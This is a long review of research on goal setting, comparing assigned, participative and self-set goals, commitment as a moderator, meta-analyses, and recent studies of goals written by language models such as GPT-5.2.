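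Patel and colleagues found that in weeks 9 to 16, people who chose their own goals and started on them immediately increased their daily steps by 1,384 more than the control group did (95 per cent confidence interval 805 to 1,963). In the eight weeks after the game stopped, the difference was 1,391 steps. No other group had consistent gains over the control group.

The headline comparisons are all with the control group, so they don't establish that chosen goals beat assigned ones. A group with a significant gain is not always significantly better than a group without one. Here the gap is probably real. The confidence interval implies a standard error of about 295 steps. If the other comparisons were about as precise, any group that was not significantly ahead of the control group in weeks 9 to 16 was ahead by less than about 580 steps. It would then have trailed the most successful group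 by at least 800 steps, which is a significant difference. However, a group could also have failed to show "consistent" gains because it did well in one period or on one measure and badly on another, and in that case the gap could be smaller.

People who chose a goal and worked up to it gradually also had no consistent gain, so choice was not enough by itself. Patel and colleagues suspected that people get discouraged when a target keeps moving away. They also suggested that choosing a goal makes people more intrinsically motivated, meaning they want to do the activity for its own sake.

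Another explanation is that the chosen goals suited people better. The trial did not hold difficulty constant. Everyone with an assigned goal had to walk 2,000 extra steps, while among those who chose, a person with a bad knee could pick 1,000 and a fitter neighbour 3,000. People who chose could also lower their goal after a bad week. That counts as a failure of commitment by the usual definition, but it may have kept some people walking who would have given up on a fixed goal. To separate fit from choice, the researchers would have needed to give another group the goals that earlier participants of similar fitness had chosen, as Latham did with the arithmetic students.

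Other experiments give some support to the idea that choice itself motivates people. In *The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes*, Patall, Cooper and Robinson (2008) pooled 41 studies of children and adults and found that having a choice raised intrinsic motivation, effort and task performance. In a review of 60 meta-analyses, Ryan, Duineveld and Di Domenico (2023) give the correlations as 0.15 for intrinsic motivation and 0.11 for effort. A correlation of 0.15 corresponds to a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations between people with and without a choice. Researchers would need roughly 175 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, and many experiments in the Latham–Erez dispute had about 20.

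Intrinsic motivation rose most when people made choices that had no bearing on the task, such as what colour of pen to use or what music to play while exercising. Patall and colleagues speculated that these choices let people express something about themselves. If so, part of the benefit of choosing a goal may have little to do with the goal, and an employer could provide it in other ways. Choice had less effect when people got a reward for the activity, as they normally do at work.

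### Anxiety and enthusiasm

Latham and Erez looked at commitment and performance, but people equally committed to a goal can feel very differently about it. Welsh, Baer and Sessions (2020), in *Hot pursuit*, argued that a high goal set by the organisation makes people anxious because they see it as a threat, while a high goal they set themselves makes them enthusiastic because they expect to gain from it. Welsh and colleagues expected anxiety to leave people more exhausted and less willing to go beyond their formal duties.

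They tested this on police officers in two cities in the American Southwest. According to *The problems with employee performance goals* in W. P. Carey Magazine, published by the business school where Welsh and Baer taught, 153 officers answered questions about how they felt about both kinds of goal, and 68 supervisors reported how much the officers helped beyond their duties. In a second study, the researchers gave 132 students either a goal of their own or one from an organisation, then asked them to stay behind and help without pay. Both studies supported the argument.

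The student experiment is better evidence of cause than the police study, because police departments and officers are likely to set goals about different things. An officer may want to get fitter or learn Spanish while the department wants more traffic stops, and the traffic-stop goal could be more worrying no matter who chose it.

A person can be both anxious about a target and committed to it, since someone who didn't care about it would have no reason to worry. Assigned goals might therefore produce as much commitment as Latham found and still harm the employer in ways he did not measure, such as by making people less willing to help a colleague. An experimenter who counts only staples or schedules would not detect this harm.

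Baer advises managers to involve employees more in setting difficult goals. This is reasonable, but the studies compared assigned goals with self-set ones, so they can't show how much a conversation with the boss would reduce the anxiety. He also told W. P. Carey Magazine that people see a goal as more achievable when they set it themselves. If he is right, a manager might reduce the anxiety by giving employees good reasons to think an assigned goal is achievable.

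### One session or many months

Most of the laboratory studies ended before participants had much chance to fail. Kernan and Lord published an exception in the same year as the Latham–Erez monograph. They gave 80 people either an assigned goal or one they had helped set, told them after the first trial how far their performance was from the goal, and had them continue for several more trials.

People with assigned goals were more committed, the opposite of Erez's usual result, possibly because people who help set a goal feel entitled to change it, whereas they see an assigned goal as the experimenter's. Among those who helped set their goals, people with a strong need for achievement were more committed and performed better than people with a weak one, so the group average may hide large differences between individuals.

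The larger the gap between goal and performance, the more people lowered their next goal, and the less well the original goals predicted performance. Kernan and Lord's predictions improved over the trials only when they included commitment, which reflected the revised goals. In a single session, a researcher measures commitment to the goal on the instruction sheet, but after a few months at work an employee may be pursuing quite a different goal.

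A small difference in commitment can also matter much more over time. As an invented example, suppose that each week 2 per cent of employees with a jointly set goal abandon it, compared with 5 per cent of those with an assigned goal that was explained to them. After one week, 98 per cent of the first group and 95 per cent of the second are still trying, a difference that an experiment with 45 people per group would be unlikely to detect. After 26 weeks, 59 per cent of the first group and 26 per cent of the second are still trying.

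Explanations may also become less effective over time. A student who is told that a goal is attainable finds out within the hour, when the experiment is already over, but a technician who is told that a new measure will be fair has months to see whether it is. If the measure proves unfair, the explanation could be worse than giving no explanation, while someone with lasting influence can ask for the measure to be changed.

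Explanations may also have lasting effects. Vansteenkiste and colleagues describe a study of a Canadian telecommunications company in which employees who thought management had explained a reorganisation well, and in a way that respected their point of view, accepted it more readily 13 months later. But employees were not randomly assigned to good and bad explanations, and people who trust their managers may both remember the explanations as better and put up with more change.

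The length of the work also cannot explain every difference between the results. The Dutch technicians had more time than Latham's and Erez's students, but they also had more at stake, more influence and a different kind of decision to make. A researcher could isolate the effect of time by giving employees the same goals for either a day or six months, keeping the explanation or their say in the goals the same, and recording every week who was still pursuing the original goal.

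## What participation contributes as information

Participation can improve results without increasing commitment. The Dutch technicians who helped design their performance measures probably knew things about the machines that the company did not. Latham had come across this possibility by accident in 1979, in the only one of his nine experiments where people who helped set their goals outperformed people assigned equally difficult goals.

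He and Lise Saari had designed that experiment to find out whether assigned goals work only when the boss is supportive. The same experimenter was supportive towards some students and less so towards others. Being supportive meant assuring students that they could do the task, encouraging questions, and asking rather than telling. Latham and colleagues later reported that the comparison was inconclusive because students in both groups found the experimenter supportive, though to different degrees.

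Having a say in the goal improved performance. Latham and Saari suggested that students who discussed their goals had asked questions about the task, and that the answers helped them understand what to do. The instructions were confusing, so even one answer could have made a difference. A person who misunderstands a task can do it badly despite being fully committed to it, and so can an AI agent that starts work without asking questions.

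Latham and Saari thought of this explanation only after seeing the results, so it needs independent support. The toy-assembly experiment provides a little. The experimenter invited questions from all the students, and those who helped set their goals finished less than one toy ahead of those with assigned goals.

### Understanding and effort

Latham and colleagues mention benefits that supporters of participation had long claimed for it: greater understanding of the task, greater satisfaction and greater effort. Researchers call better understanding a cognitive benefit, and greater effort or commitment a motivational one. In 1968, Locke suggested that participation might help only to the extent that it changed people's goals. Twenty years later, in his commentary on the joint experiments, he thought it might also have cognitive benefits.

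A manager has to give her staff a say in the goal if participation works by raising commitment, but if it works by improving understanding, she can ask them what they know about the job and then set the goal herself.

The information that participation contributes may also explain some of the results at the Harwood pajama factory. Coch and French reported that in the groups where everybody took part, workers made suggestions so fast that the stenographer had trouble writing them down. The workers were helping to redesign their own jobs, and some of their later output may have come from a better design. The pressers had no say in the design of their new job, so it may have been designed less well.

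### The clamps in the storeroom

Suppose a workshop glues picture frames in a press that takes four minutes per frame, so it could finish 15 an hour. The crew makes only 12 because the press stands idle for 12 minutes of every hour while someone fetches clamps from a storeroom across the yard. The manager knows the output but not the reason. She assigns a goal of 15 and explains why the customers need the frames, and the crew's commitment to the goal averages 4.2 out of 5. The workers might cross the yard a little faster, but output stays close to 12.

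If she had discussed the goal with the crew, someone would probably have mentioned the clamps. The crew could then have kept the clamps beside the press and made 15 frames an hour, even with their commitment unchanged at 4.2.

The discussion might instead change the target. If the clamps have to stay in the storeroom, the manager could lower the goal to 12 and move a worker the slower line doesn't need to another line. The workshop as a whole would then produce more, again with no change in commitment.

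The example also shows a problem with holding difficulty constant. A researcher might take the goal of 15 from the crew that moved its clamps and assign it to a second crew that still fetches them. That goal is exactly what the first crew's press can produce, but a quarter more than the second crew's can. The second crew would soon discover this, and its commitment would probably fall. Because both crews had the same goal, the researcher would attribute the first crew's higher commitment and output to participation, when the difference came from where the crews kept their clamps.

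### Separating the method from the goal

In 1994, Latham, Winters and Locke published an experiment that separated taking part in choosing a method from taking part in setting a goal. Locke and Latham described it in their 2002 article in *American Psychologist*. On a task that was complex for them, some people helped set their goal and others were assigned a goal of the same level. In both conditions, some people worked out their strategy in a group and others did so alone.

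Having a say in the goal made no difference to performance, as in most of Latham's earlier experiments. But people who worked out their strategy with others performed better than people who did so alone. Those who took part in a discussion had better strategies and more confidence (self-efficacy), and these two factors statistically accounted for the link between group discussion and performance.

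By contrast, in Latham and Steele's toy-assembly experiment, which also separated the two kinds of participation, having a say in how to do the work made no significant difference. But stapling paper into a toy leaves little to work out, and each student made the decisions without a group to learn from.

In the toy experiment, Latham and Steele gave one student's decisions to another, which let them compare making a decision with merely carrying it out. The 1994 study lacked such a comparison. People who discussed their strategy received ideas from others, but they also had company and encouragement, and perhaps felt some obligation to the group. The researchers could have isolated the effect of the ideas by giving the groups' strategies in writing to people working alone. If those people had done as well as the groups, the information would have been enough to explain the groups' performance.

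### Complex tasks

If participation works by spreading knowledge, it should help more when there is more to know. In the arithmetic experiment, there was almost nothing to discuss. Students who helped set their goals talked with the experimenter about whether a goal was difficult but attainable, not about how to average seven numbers, which they had just practised for five minutes. A programmer, by contrast, can write the wrong program because she has misunderstood what its users want, and a ten-minute conversation might save her a week of work.

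Campbell and Gingrich tested this with computer programmers at work in 1986. Each programmer had either a simple or a complex program to write, and a supervisor either assigned the target or set it together with the programmer. Participation improved performance on the complex programs but not on the simple ones. Campbell and Gingrich favoured the explanation that programmers understood a complex job better after discussing it with the supervisor.

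This evidence is realistic because the programmers were doing their ordinary jobs. But a commitment theory could predict the same result. Complex programs are usually harder to finish on time, and commitment matters most for hard goals, so greater commitment might also have improved performance only on the complex programs.

Measuring what people have learned helps to distinguish these explanations. *The impact of social interaction on performance of decision tasks* reports an experiment that examined people's working knowledge and performance on decisions of varying complexity. Interacting with others greatly improved both on complex tasks, but made no difference to performance on simple ones. The gain in knowledge favours the cognitive explanation, because commitment could improve performance without anybody learning anything. However, committed people may also listen more carefully and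 so learn more.

### The information-exchange view

Locke, Alavi and Wagner (1997), in *Participation in Decision Making*, extended this idea to participation in general, arguing that its main benefit is cognitive rather than motivational because it gets people to exchange information. On this view, a manager deciding whether to consult her staff should think more about who knows what than about whether they will feel involved.

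Participation can carry information both ways between a manager and her workers, while "tell and sell" carries it only from the manager. If the workers only need to know why a goal is important or attainable, she can explain that without a discussion, and "tell and sell" may do as well as participation, as Latham believed. But explaining a goal doesn't tell her what the workers know. The frame makers' manager could have explained her goal of 15 very well without ever learning about the clamps.

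In the joint experiments, participants had little private knowledge of this kind. The experimenters had designed the task, so students were unlikely to tell them anything useful about it. Students could still learn tricks from each other in a group discussion. That might help explain why, in Experiment 3, the method of setting goals affected performance only among the less able students, who had the most to learn. Employees in an office or a factory often know much more than their manager about the details of the work, so the laboratory results probably understate the cognitive benefit of consulting them.

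### When the knowledge gets through

Exchanging information can improve results only if people know different things, the task is complex enough for that knowledge to matter, and somebody acts on what the others say. If the frame makers tell their manager about the clamps but she leaves the clamps in the storeroom, output stays at 12. The crew may also conclude that the consultation was a formality and commit less to the next goal.

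People who know different things may not share them in a meeting. In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student-body president. When every member had read all the information, 83 per cent of the groups chose the candidate with the most good qualities. When each member saw only some of that candidate's strengths, fewer than a quarter of the groups chose him, although together the members still had all the information. The groups had mostly discussed what every member already knew.

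A manager who gathers her staff to discuss a target may not hear about a bottleneck, especially if only one person has noticed it. She would do better to ask each of them separately what slows the work down.

Employees may also have good reasons to keep quiet. The close-knit pressers at Harwood held down their output, although one of them produced far more when she worked alone. A presser who explained how to work faster might have expected management to cut the piece rate, and the others would have turned on her. The frame makers might likewise keep quiet about the clamps if they expected the manager to raise the goal as soon as they moved them. The information-exchange view therefore still has to take some account of motivation, because people need a reason to share what they know.

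### How far the two benefits can be separated

Self-efficacy makes the 1994 result harder to classify as cognitive or motivational. It is a belief, so a psychologist can reasonably call it cognitive. But confident people also tend to set themselves higher goals and keep trying after a setback, and in Hollenbeck and Klein's model the expectation of success is one of the two main sources of commitment. If discussing a strategy improves performance partly by raising self-efficacy, part of the benefit looks motivational.

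An invented example shows how much the source of the confidence matters. Suppose that discussing a method in a group leads each person to complete four more schedules. The discussion improves the average strategy by two points on a ten-point scale, and each point adds one schedule when confidence stays the same. It also raises confidence by ten points on a 100-point scale, and each point adds 0.2 schedules. Strategy and confidence therefore account for two extra schedules each.

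But people may be more confident because they have found a better method, or because their group encouraged them. If each one-point improvement in strategy raises confidence by four points, better strategies explain eight of the ten points of confidence. Information then accounts for 3.6 of the four extra schedules and encouragement for 0.4. If each improvement raises confidence by only one point, information accounts for 2.4 schedules and encouragement for 1.6.

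Researchers can try to estimate how closely confidence follows strategy, but they can't randomly assign people to devise a good strategy or to feel confident. An able student is likely to do both. It is also unclear which comes first, because someone who already feels confident may try more strategies and so find a better one.

Even a perfect estimate would leave an overlap between cognitive and motivational gains. In the version where information accounts for 3.6 schedules, 1.6 of them come from people who are more confident because they know a better method. If that confidence makes them work longer or give up less easily, their gain is both cognitive and motivational, and assigning it to one category is a matter of definition.

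Information can also raise commitment directly. In the "sell" condition of the third joint experiment, the experimenter told students why they could reach the goal. These students seemed somewhat more committed than students who were only given an order, although the difference could be due to chance. Li and Butler's experiment gives better evidence that reasons raise commitment to assigned goals. So when participation raises commitment, some of the increase may come from what people learned in the discussion rather than from having had a say.

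The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Locke and his co-authors made in 1997. Working out a method with other people can improve performance on a complex task even when having a say in the goal does not. It is much less certain that the improvement comes from information alone. A researcher could easily remove part of that uncertainty. After a group has discussed its method but before it starts work, the researcher could measure commitment and ask each member to describe the method, then do the same with people who had only read the group's conclusions. If both sets of people described the method equally well but the group was more committed, the extra commitment could not have come from understanding the method better.

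## What the pooled studies say about commitment

Most of the experiments in this dispute had about 20 people in each group, too few to reliably detect a modest benefit of participation. A meta-analysis can detect smaller effects because it pools many studies. Researchers have used meta-analyses to study whether participation improves performance, what makes people commit to a goal, and whether hard goals work only for people committed to them.

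### Participation and performance

In 1988 Latham, Erez and Locke summarised Latham's research with a tally in which eight of nine experiments showed virtually no benefit from participation. Mento, Steel and Karren (1987), in *A Meta-Analytic Study of the Effects of Goal Setting on Task Performance*, had already criticised such tallies, which leave out the size of each effect and the number of people tested. Adding more studies to a tally can also make a wrong conclusion look more certain.

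If participation improves performance by 0.2 standard deviations, an experiment with 20 people in each group would find a significant difference only about 9 per cent of the time. Nine such experiments would produce slightly less than one significant result on average. Latham's one significant result is therefore about what a small benefit would produce, but it would also be unsurprising if participation had no benefit.

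Mento and his colleagues searched the literature from 1966 to 1984 and averaged the effect sizes. They expressed each average in standard deviations, then converted it into output by counting one standard deviation as a fifth of a typical worker's production.

| Comparison | Studies | People | Advantage in standard deviations | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard goals over easy goals | 70 | 7,407 | 0.58 | 11.6% |
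| Specific, hard goals over do-best or no goals | 49 | 5,844 | 0.44 | 8.9% |
| Participatively set goals over assigned goals | 7 | 343 | 0.21 | about 4% |
| The same, with difficulty held constant | 6 | 267 | 0.20 | 4% |

The fourth row excludes the third row's study of Weyerhaeuser engineers and scientists, who set higher goals than their supervisors assigned. Leaving it out hardly changed the average, so higher goals can't explain the advantage of participation in the other six studies.

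The advantage of participation is uncertain. The six studies included only 267 people, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.04 to 0.44 standard deviations. Participation might do nothing, or it might help as much as having a specific goal does. Two of the studies favoured assigned goals, and Mento and colleagues called the result inconclusive.

One of the six was Latham and Saari's second brainstorming study, which had confusing instructions. In so small a pool, a single study can change the average considerably. For example, if this one had supplied 60 of the 267 people and an advantage of 0.6, the other five would average only 0.09. Mento and his colleagues had to leave out the arithmetic experiment, which found no significant benefit of participation, because they lacked the necessary statistics. If they had included it as an effect of zero with about 40 people,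 the average would have fallen to about 0.18.

The more serious limitation is that Latham was an author of all seven studies. The search ended in December 1984, before Erez published her main experiments on participation, so the average can't settle the dispute between them. It does show that even Latham's experiments slightly favoured participation on average. He usually explained assigned goals and treated people considerately, so the advantage of participation would probably be larger where managers do neither.

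Mark Tubbs pooled much the same literature in his doctoral thesis and published a version in a journal in 1986, also too early to include Erez's main experiments. Tubbs (1985), in *A meta-analysis of the goal-setting/performance literature*, found strong support for Locke's original propositions, but results also varied widely between studies, especially experiments, by more than chance and unreliable measurement could explain. An average can mislead when results vary this way, because if participation helps a lot after a bare order and not at all after a good explanation, the average describes neither case.

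The way researchers sort studies can also distort the result. In their 1984 meta-analysis, Chidester and Grigsby counted a goal as participative if people had helped set it or if the experimenter had verified that they accepted it. Mento and his colleagues objected that a worker can accept an assigned goal without helping to set it. Under the 1984 definition, many of Latham's assigned goals would count as evidence for participation.

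John Wagner and Richard Gooding published two meta-analyses in 1987 on participation in decisions of all kinds, not just goals. Locke and Latham later cited them as finding a correlation of only 0.11 between participation and performance. That corresponds to a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, very close to the figure for goals. Wagner and Gooding also found much stronger relationships in studies where the same people reported both their participation and the outcomes, perhaps because people who like their jobs rate both highly.

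### Reviews of who sets the goal

*Unique Effects of Setting Goals on Behavior Change* (Epton, Currie and Armitage, 2017) pooled far more data, with 384 tests from 141 papers and 16,523 people. It included only randomised experiments that compared people given a goal with similar people who had no goal or a vague one. About half the tests used cognitive tasks such as mazes, and most of the rest concerned sport, production, health or education. Setting a goal improved results by 0.34 standard deviations on average.

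It made no difference whether people set the goal themselves, agreed on it with someone else or had it assigned. One sentence in the discussion lists "set by someone else" among the features of an ideal goal, but this is probably a slip, because the next paragraph describes "clear evidence" of no difference and the results section reports no advantage for assigned goals.

The finding comes from a broad set of experiments, but it is indirect because most of them compared a goal with a control condition, and Epton and colleagues then compared the effects across experiments. One study might assign goals to students solving puzzles, while another might ask adults to set their own weight-loss goals. Such differences in tasks and people make it hard to isolate the effect of who set the goal.

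The goals also differed in difficulty. Difficult goals produced an effect of 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for both easy and moderate ones. If people tended to choose moderate goals while experimenters assigned difficult ones, the effect of assigned goals should have been larger by about 0.2. Equal results would then suggest that choosing a goal has some benefit that offsets its lower difficulty. Epton and her colleagues suggested instead that people given a say may have set poor goals, since few studies trained them in goal setting or allowed much time for discussion.

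Their clearest results about how people set goals concern other people's involvement. Effects were 0.41 standard deviations larger for goals set in public and 0.48 larger for goals set for a group. This fits Erez and Arad's finding that group discussion helps even when people have no say in the goal. However, these are again comparisons between studies, and a group may not have chosen its goal.

Barends, Janssen and Velghe (2016) reviewed workplace research for the CIPD, a British professional body for people who work in human resources. Their review, *Rapid evidence assessment of the research literature*, similarly found no clear support for the belief that participative or self-set goals improve performance more than assigned ones. They cited a 2011 meta-analysis by Kleingeld, van Mierlo and Arends in which participation made no difference to the effect of group goals on group performance.

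Barends and colleagues also cited work by Harkins and Lowe, who found that goals set by an experimenter had more effect than goals people set themselves. One reason may be that people who are assigned a goal expect somebody to judge the result. Employees usually expect a manager to judge their work whoever set the goal, so this advantage of assigned goals may disappear in an ordinary job. Assigned goals also tend to be harder, which could explain the same finding.

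### What makes people commit

Two meta-analyses examined the causes of commitment more directly. In 1992 Wofford, Goodwin and Premack pooled 78 goal-setting studies and found that self-efficacy and expecting to reach the goal both predicted commitment. Klein and colleagues (1999), in *Goal commitment and the goal-setting process*, pooled 83 independent samples to study the causes and effects of commitment. Barends and his colleagues cite this work for the conclusion that people commit more strongly when a goal seems important or attractive and when they think they have the skills to reach it.

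These are the two broad sources of commitment that Hollenbeck and Klein proposed in 1987. The agreement is encouraging, but it isn't independent, because Klein and Hollenbeck also worked on the 1999 analysis. A correlation between confidence and commitment also doesn't show which comes first. A runner who is confident of finishing a marathon may commit to it, but a committed runner may also train harder and become more confident.

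The link with confidence is particularly hard to interpret because the older questionnaires partly measured how attainable a goal seemed. Suppose seven of nine questions measure determination, two measure whether the goal looks attainable, and determination is unrelated to attainability. The total score will correlate at about 0.27 with people's expectation of success because two of the questions measure that expectation. So confidence probably influences commitment less than it appears to on the older scales.

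Barends and his colleagues also cite the 1999 analysis for the claim that employees are more committed to goals they are allowed to choose. This supports Erez on commitment, but the pooled results on performance are closer to Latham's view. The two findings are compatible if each step in Erez's model is fairly weak.

If participation raised commitment by half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, and each standard deviation of commitment raised performance by 0.2 standard deviations, participation would raise performance by only 0.1 standard deviations through commitment. An experimenter would need about 60 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect on commitment, but about 1,600 in each group for the same chance of detecting the effect on performance. A single study could therefore find a difference in commitment, as Erez expected, and no detectable difference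 in performance, as Latham expected.

The content of a goal may also affect confidence, whoever sets it. *The performance and psychological effects of goal setting in sport*, a review of 27 studies, distinguishes process goals, which are about technique, from performance goals, which are about a personal score, and outcome goals, which are about beating others. For a tennis player, these might be to keep her wrist firm, to land 70 per cent of her first serves, and to win the match.

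Process goals raised self-efficacy by 1.11 standard deviations and performance by 1.36. Performance goals raised performance by 0.44, and outcome goals raised it by only 0.09. The advantage of process goals is very large, and the review had few studies of each kind of goal, so the advantage may well shrink as more evidence comes in. But it gives coaches some reason to think as carefully about what a goal requires an athlete to do as about whether the athlete helped choose it.

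### Whether hard goals need commitment

Researchers usually write the claim that commitment is a moderator as an equation:

performance = a + b(difficulty) + c(commitment) + d(difficulty × commitment)

The last term, the interaction, is the important one. Raising difficulty by one unit changes performance by b + d × commitment. Harder goals work equally well for everyone if d is zero, and better for more committed people if d is positive.

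In an invented scheduling task, students have goals between 8 and 16 schedules and rate their commitment from 1 to 5. Let a be 9.6, b be −0.2, c be −1.6 and d be 0.2. A student with a goal of 16 and a commitment of 5 will then complete 9.6 − 3.2 − 8 + 16, or 14.4 schedules. The equation gives these results for other students:

| Commitment | Goal of 8 | Goal of 12 | Goal of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
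| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 9.6 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 8 | 11.2 | 14.4 |

Students with no real commitment complete eight schedules whatever their goal, while fully committed students complete 6.4 more when the goal rises from 8 to 16. Commitment makes no difference to performance with the easy goal, which everybody reaches.

The coefficient b gives the effect of difficulty when commitment is zero, and c gives the effect of commitment when the goal is zero. Neither situation occurs in this task, so the negative values of b and c don't mean that difficulty and commitment reduce performance here.

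Donovan and Radosevich (1998), in *The moderating role of goal commitment on the goal difficulty performance relationship*, pooled the few studies that had tested the interaction between goal commitment and goal difficulty. They found that it accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variance in performance. This fits poorly with a theory that treats commitment as essential.

Locke and Latham still maintained in 2002 that commitment matters most when goals are difficult, and cited the 1999 analysis by Klein and his colleagues. This is the same interaction, expressed as the effect of commitment rather than of difficulty. One more unit of commitment changes performance by c + d × difficulty. In the scheduling example, it makes no difference for a goal of 8 and adds 1.6 schedules for a goal of 16.

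The two claims are less contradictory than they seem, because a small share of the variance can conceal a large effect on some people. Suppose that half the students have a goal of 8 and half a goal of 16, and that luck and skill add variation with a standard deviation of four schedules. The share of variance due to the interaction then depends heavily on how widely commitment varies, even though the equation stays the same:

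| Answers about commitment | Share of variance due to the interaction | Students needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 1 to 5 | 6.1% | about 100 |
| Spread evenly from 3 to 5 | 1.9% | about 300 |
| Half 4, half 5 | 0.7% | about 790 |

In the second and third rows, the interaction accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variance, just as Donovan and Radosevich found. Yet in this task harder goals don't improve uncommitted people's performance. The analysis can't show this clearly because it includes so few of them, which is the restriction of range that Rakestraw had complained about.

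Imprecise measurement weakens the result further. Mento and his colleagues put the average reliability of questionnaires about goal difficulty at 0.72, which means that 72 per cent of the variance in answers reflected real differences. If a commitment questionnaire had a reliability of 0.80, the product of the difficulty and commitment scores would have a reliability of only about 0.58, assuming the two are unrelated. An interaction that explained 5 per cent of the variance would then seem to explain about 3 per cent. This problem is smaller when an experimenter assigns the goals and so knows exactly how difficult they are.

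These arguments show that Donovan and Radosevich's result is compatible with a strong need for commitment, but they don't establish that need, because a very small interaction would produce the same result. Better evidence would have to come from experiments like Erez and Zidon's, which included people who rejected their goals. Mento and his colleagues left that study out of one of their analyses because its participants each received a series of goals, which makes it hard to compare with experiments on separate groups.

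### Different meanings of commitment

The result also depends on how researchers define and measure commitment. Donovan and Radosevich found that the size of the interaction differed between studies that measured commitment by self-report and those that measured it by the discrepancy between assigned and personal goals. Tubbs had argued in 1993 that researchers needed a clearer definition of commitment before they could test whether it was a moderator.

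Suppose two workers receive a target of 16. One accepts it, while the other privately aims for 10 and works steadily towards that. If the researcher records 16 as the difficulty of both goals, the second worker looks uncommitted, and her low output supports an interaction between goal difficulty and commitment. If the researcher instead records the goals they are pursuing, 16 and 10, the difference in difficulty explains the difference in output, and the second worker may truthfully say she is fully committed to 10. The same behaviour then no longer supports the interaction.

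An analysis can reasonably use either the assigned goal or the personal goal, depending on the question. An employer who wants to know whether people will pursue the target should use the assigned goal, while a psychologist studying how people pursue the goals they actually have should use the personal one. An average that pools both kinds of study can't be used to answer either question.

### Trying to increase commitment

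Epton and her colleagues found that the effect of goal setting was 0.19 standard deviations smaller in the 74 tests where researchers asked people how committed they were before they started the task. Epton's team suggested that the question may make some people realise they don't care about the goal. If so, researchers who follow Hollenbeck and Klein's advice to measure commitment in every study may be weakening the effect they want to understand.

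But the studies that measured commitment may have differed from the others in many ways. The review also tested dozens of possible influences on goal setting, and a few would look significant by chance. This one had a p-value of 0.03, so it could easily be one of them.

Epton and her colleagues also pooled 27 tests in which researchers combined a goal with a technique meant to increase commitment, such as asking people to affirm that they would change their behavior. The combination improved results by 0.20 standard deviations, significantly less than the 0.34 for goal setting alone. They took this as a sign that trying to increase commitment can be harmful when goals are easy or moderate.

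That conclusion is too strong, because the two figures come from different sets of studies. The tests of the combination averaged about 213 people, compared with 43 in the main analysis. Small studies often exaggerate effects, since researchers are more likely to publish them when the results are striking, and Epton and her colleagues found signs of this in their data. The same kind of comparison makes feedback look useless, because goals combined with feedback did no better than the control conditions in Epton's review. Yet Mento and his colleagues had found that adding feedback to a specific, hard goal improved performance by 0.87 standard deviations in three experiments that directly compared such goals with and without feedback.

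Commitment should also matter least for easy goals, as in the scheduling example, where it made no difference to students with a goal of eight. Only one of the 27 tests used a difficult goal.

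## People's commitment to goals written by a chatbot

Nearly all the goals in the pooled studies came from the participants or from other people, but someone who wants a goal today can also ask a chatbot to write one. This separates authorship (who writes the goal) from influence (who has a say in what the goal is). The older experiments had little reason to distinguish the two. A goal of 12 class schedules, for example, has hardly any wording, so a student who helped set it could influence only the number. Someone who wants to get fitter could choose that aim and let a chatbot write the goal, or write ten goals and let a program choose among them.

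### Goals written from a reflection on the past year

*Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) compared goals that people wrote themselves with goals that a language model wrote for them. The participants were 470 American adults, recruited around New Year, who had not already made resolutions. Each first wrote at least 100 words about the past year, including what had felt rewarding or frustrating.

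The researchers then randomly divided them into two groups. One group read a short definition of SMART goals (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound) and wrote three. For the other group, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote three SMART goals from each person's reflection. These participants had to retype the goals word for word, so that both groups did some typing.

The model's goals were much better formed, by 2.26 standard deviations on a SMART scale that another language model applied. Human raters who scored 90 of the goals agreed. But people felt less attached to them:

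| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Own goals | Model's goals | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological ownership (feeling that the goals are "mine") | 6.22 | 4.19 | 1.38 |
| Commitment | 6.05 | 4.53 | 1.19 |
| Importance | 6.30 | 4.92 | 1.13 |
| Self-efficacy | 5.70 | 4.98 | 0.62 |
| Difficulty | 4.66 | 4.09 | 0.41 |

The model's goals seemed easier, so greater difficulty can't explain the lower commitment. Commitment also varied about twice as much among people given the model's goals. By a rough calculation, a person with the model's goals would be more committed than a person with their own goals about one time in five.

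Two weeks later, 332 people answered a second survey. Of those who had written their own goals, 73 per cent had acted on at least two of the three, compared with 47 per cent of those given the model's goals. Those who wrote their own also remembered them better, but this may have little to do with commitment, because people generally remember a sentence they composed better than one they copied.

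The difference in action is more important, but it relies on self-reports, and some people may have acted on their goals even without the experiment. Someone who already swims every week could write a goal about swimming and truthfully report two weeks later that she had acted on it. The model could write her such a goal only if she had mentioned swimming in her reflection. Asking people beforehand what they were already doing would have removed this doubt.

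The gap in commitment also narrowed, from about 1.7 points to 1.3 among people who returned. Commitment fell by 0.41 among those who wrote their own goals and by only 0.05 among those given the model's goals. Chi and colleagues attribute the smaller fall to a floor effect, meaning that commitment to the model's goals had little room to drop. That is unlikely, because average commitment to those goals was above the middle of the scale. Some of the initial enthusiasm for self-written goals probably wore off.

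### A comparison with Latham's assigned goals

In the third joint experiment, students who were simply ordered to meet a goal were about 0.7 standard deviations less committed than students who had helped set theirs. The gap was larger for the model's goals, but the two results are only roughly comparable because Chi's team compared the model's goals with self-set ones and measured commitment with a single statement about each goal.

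Latham ran many experiments with assigned goals, so Chi and colleagues are mistaken when they argue that goal-setting theory implicitly assumed that people set their own. But his view that a reasonable work goal falls inside an employee's "zone of indifference" may explain why the model did worse. A manager can expect a typist to accept a target for lines per hour, but few people would let a program in an online survey decide what they should do with their private lives. The model was also instructed to write three goals and nothing else, so people were not given reasons for their goals, as they would be under "tell and sell".

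No group in the experiment received goals from a human stranger or coach, so the results can't show whether people objected to a machine writing their goals or would have objected to anyone else doing so.

### Five chatbots and one goal of one's own

In December 2024, Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues asked 543 people in the UK to name a personal goal, such as running a marathon or learning Python, and to make an if-then plan for it (*Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, 2026). Such a plan links a situation to an action, as in "if I finish lunch, then I will practise for 20 minutes".

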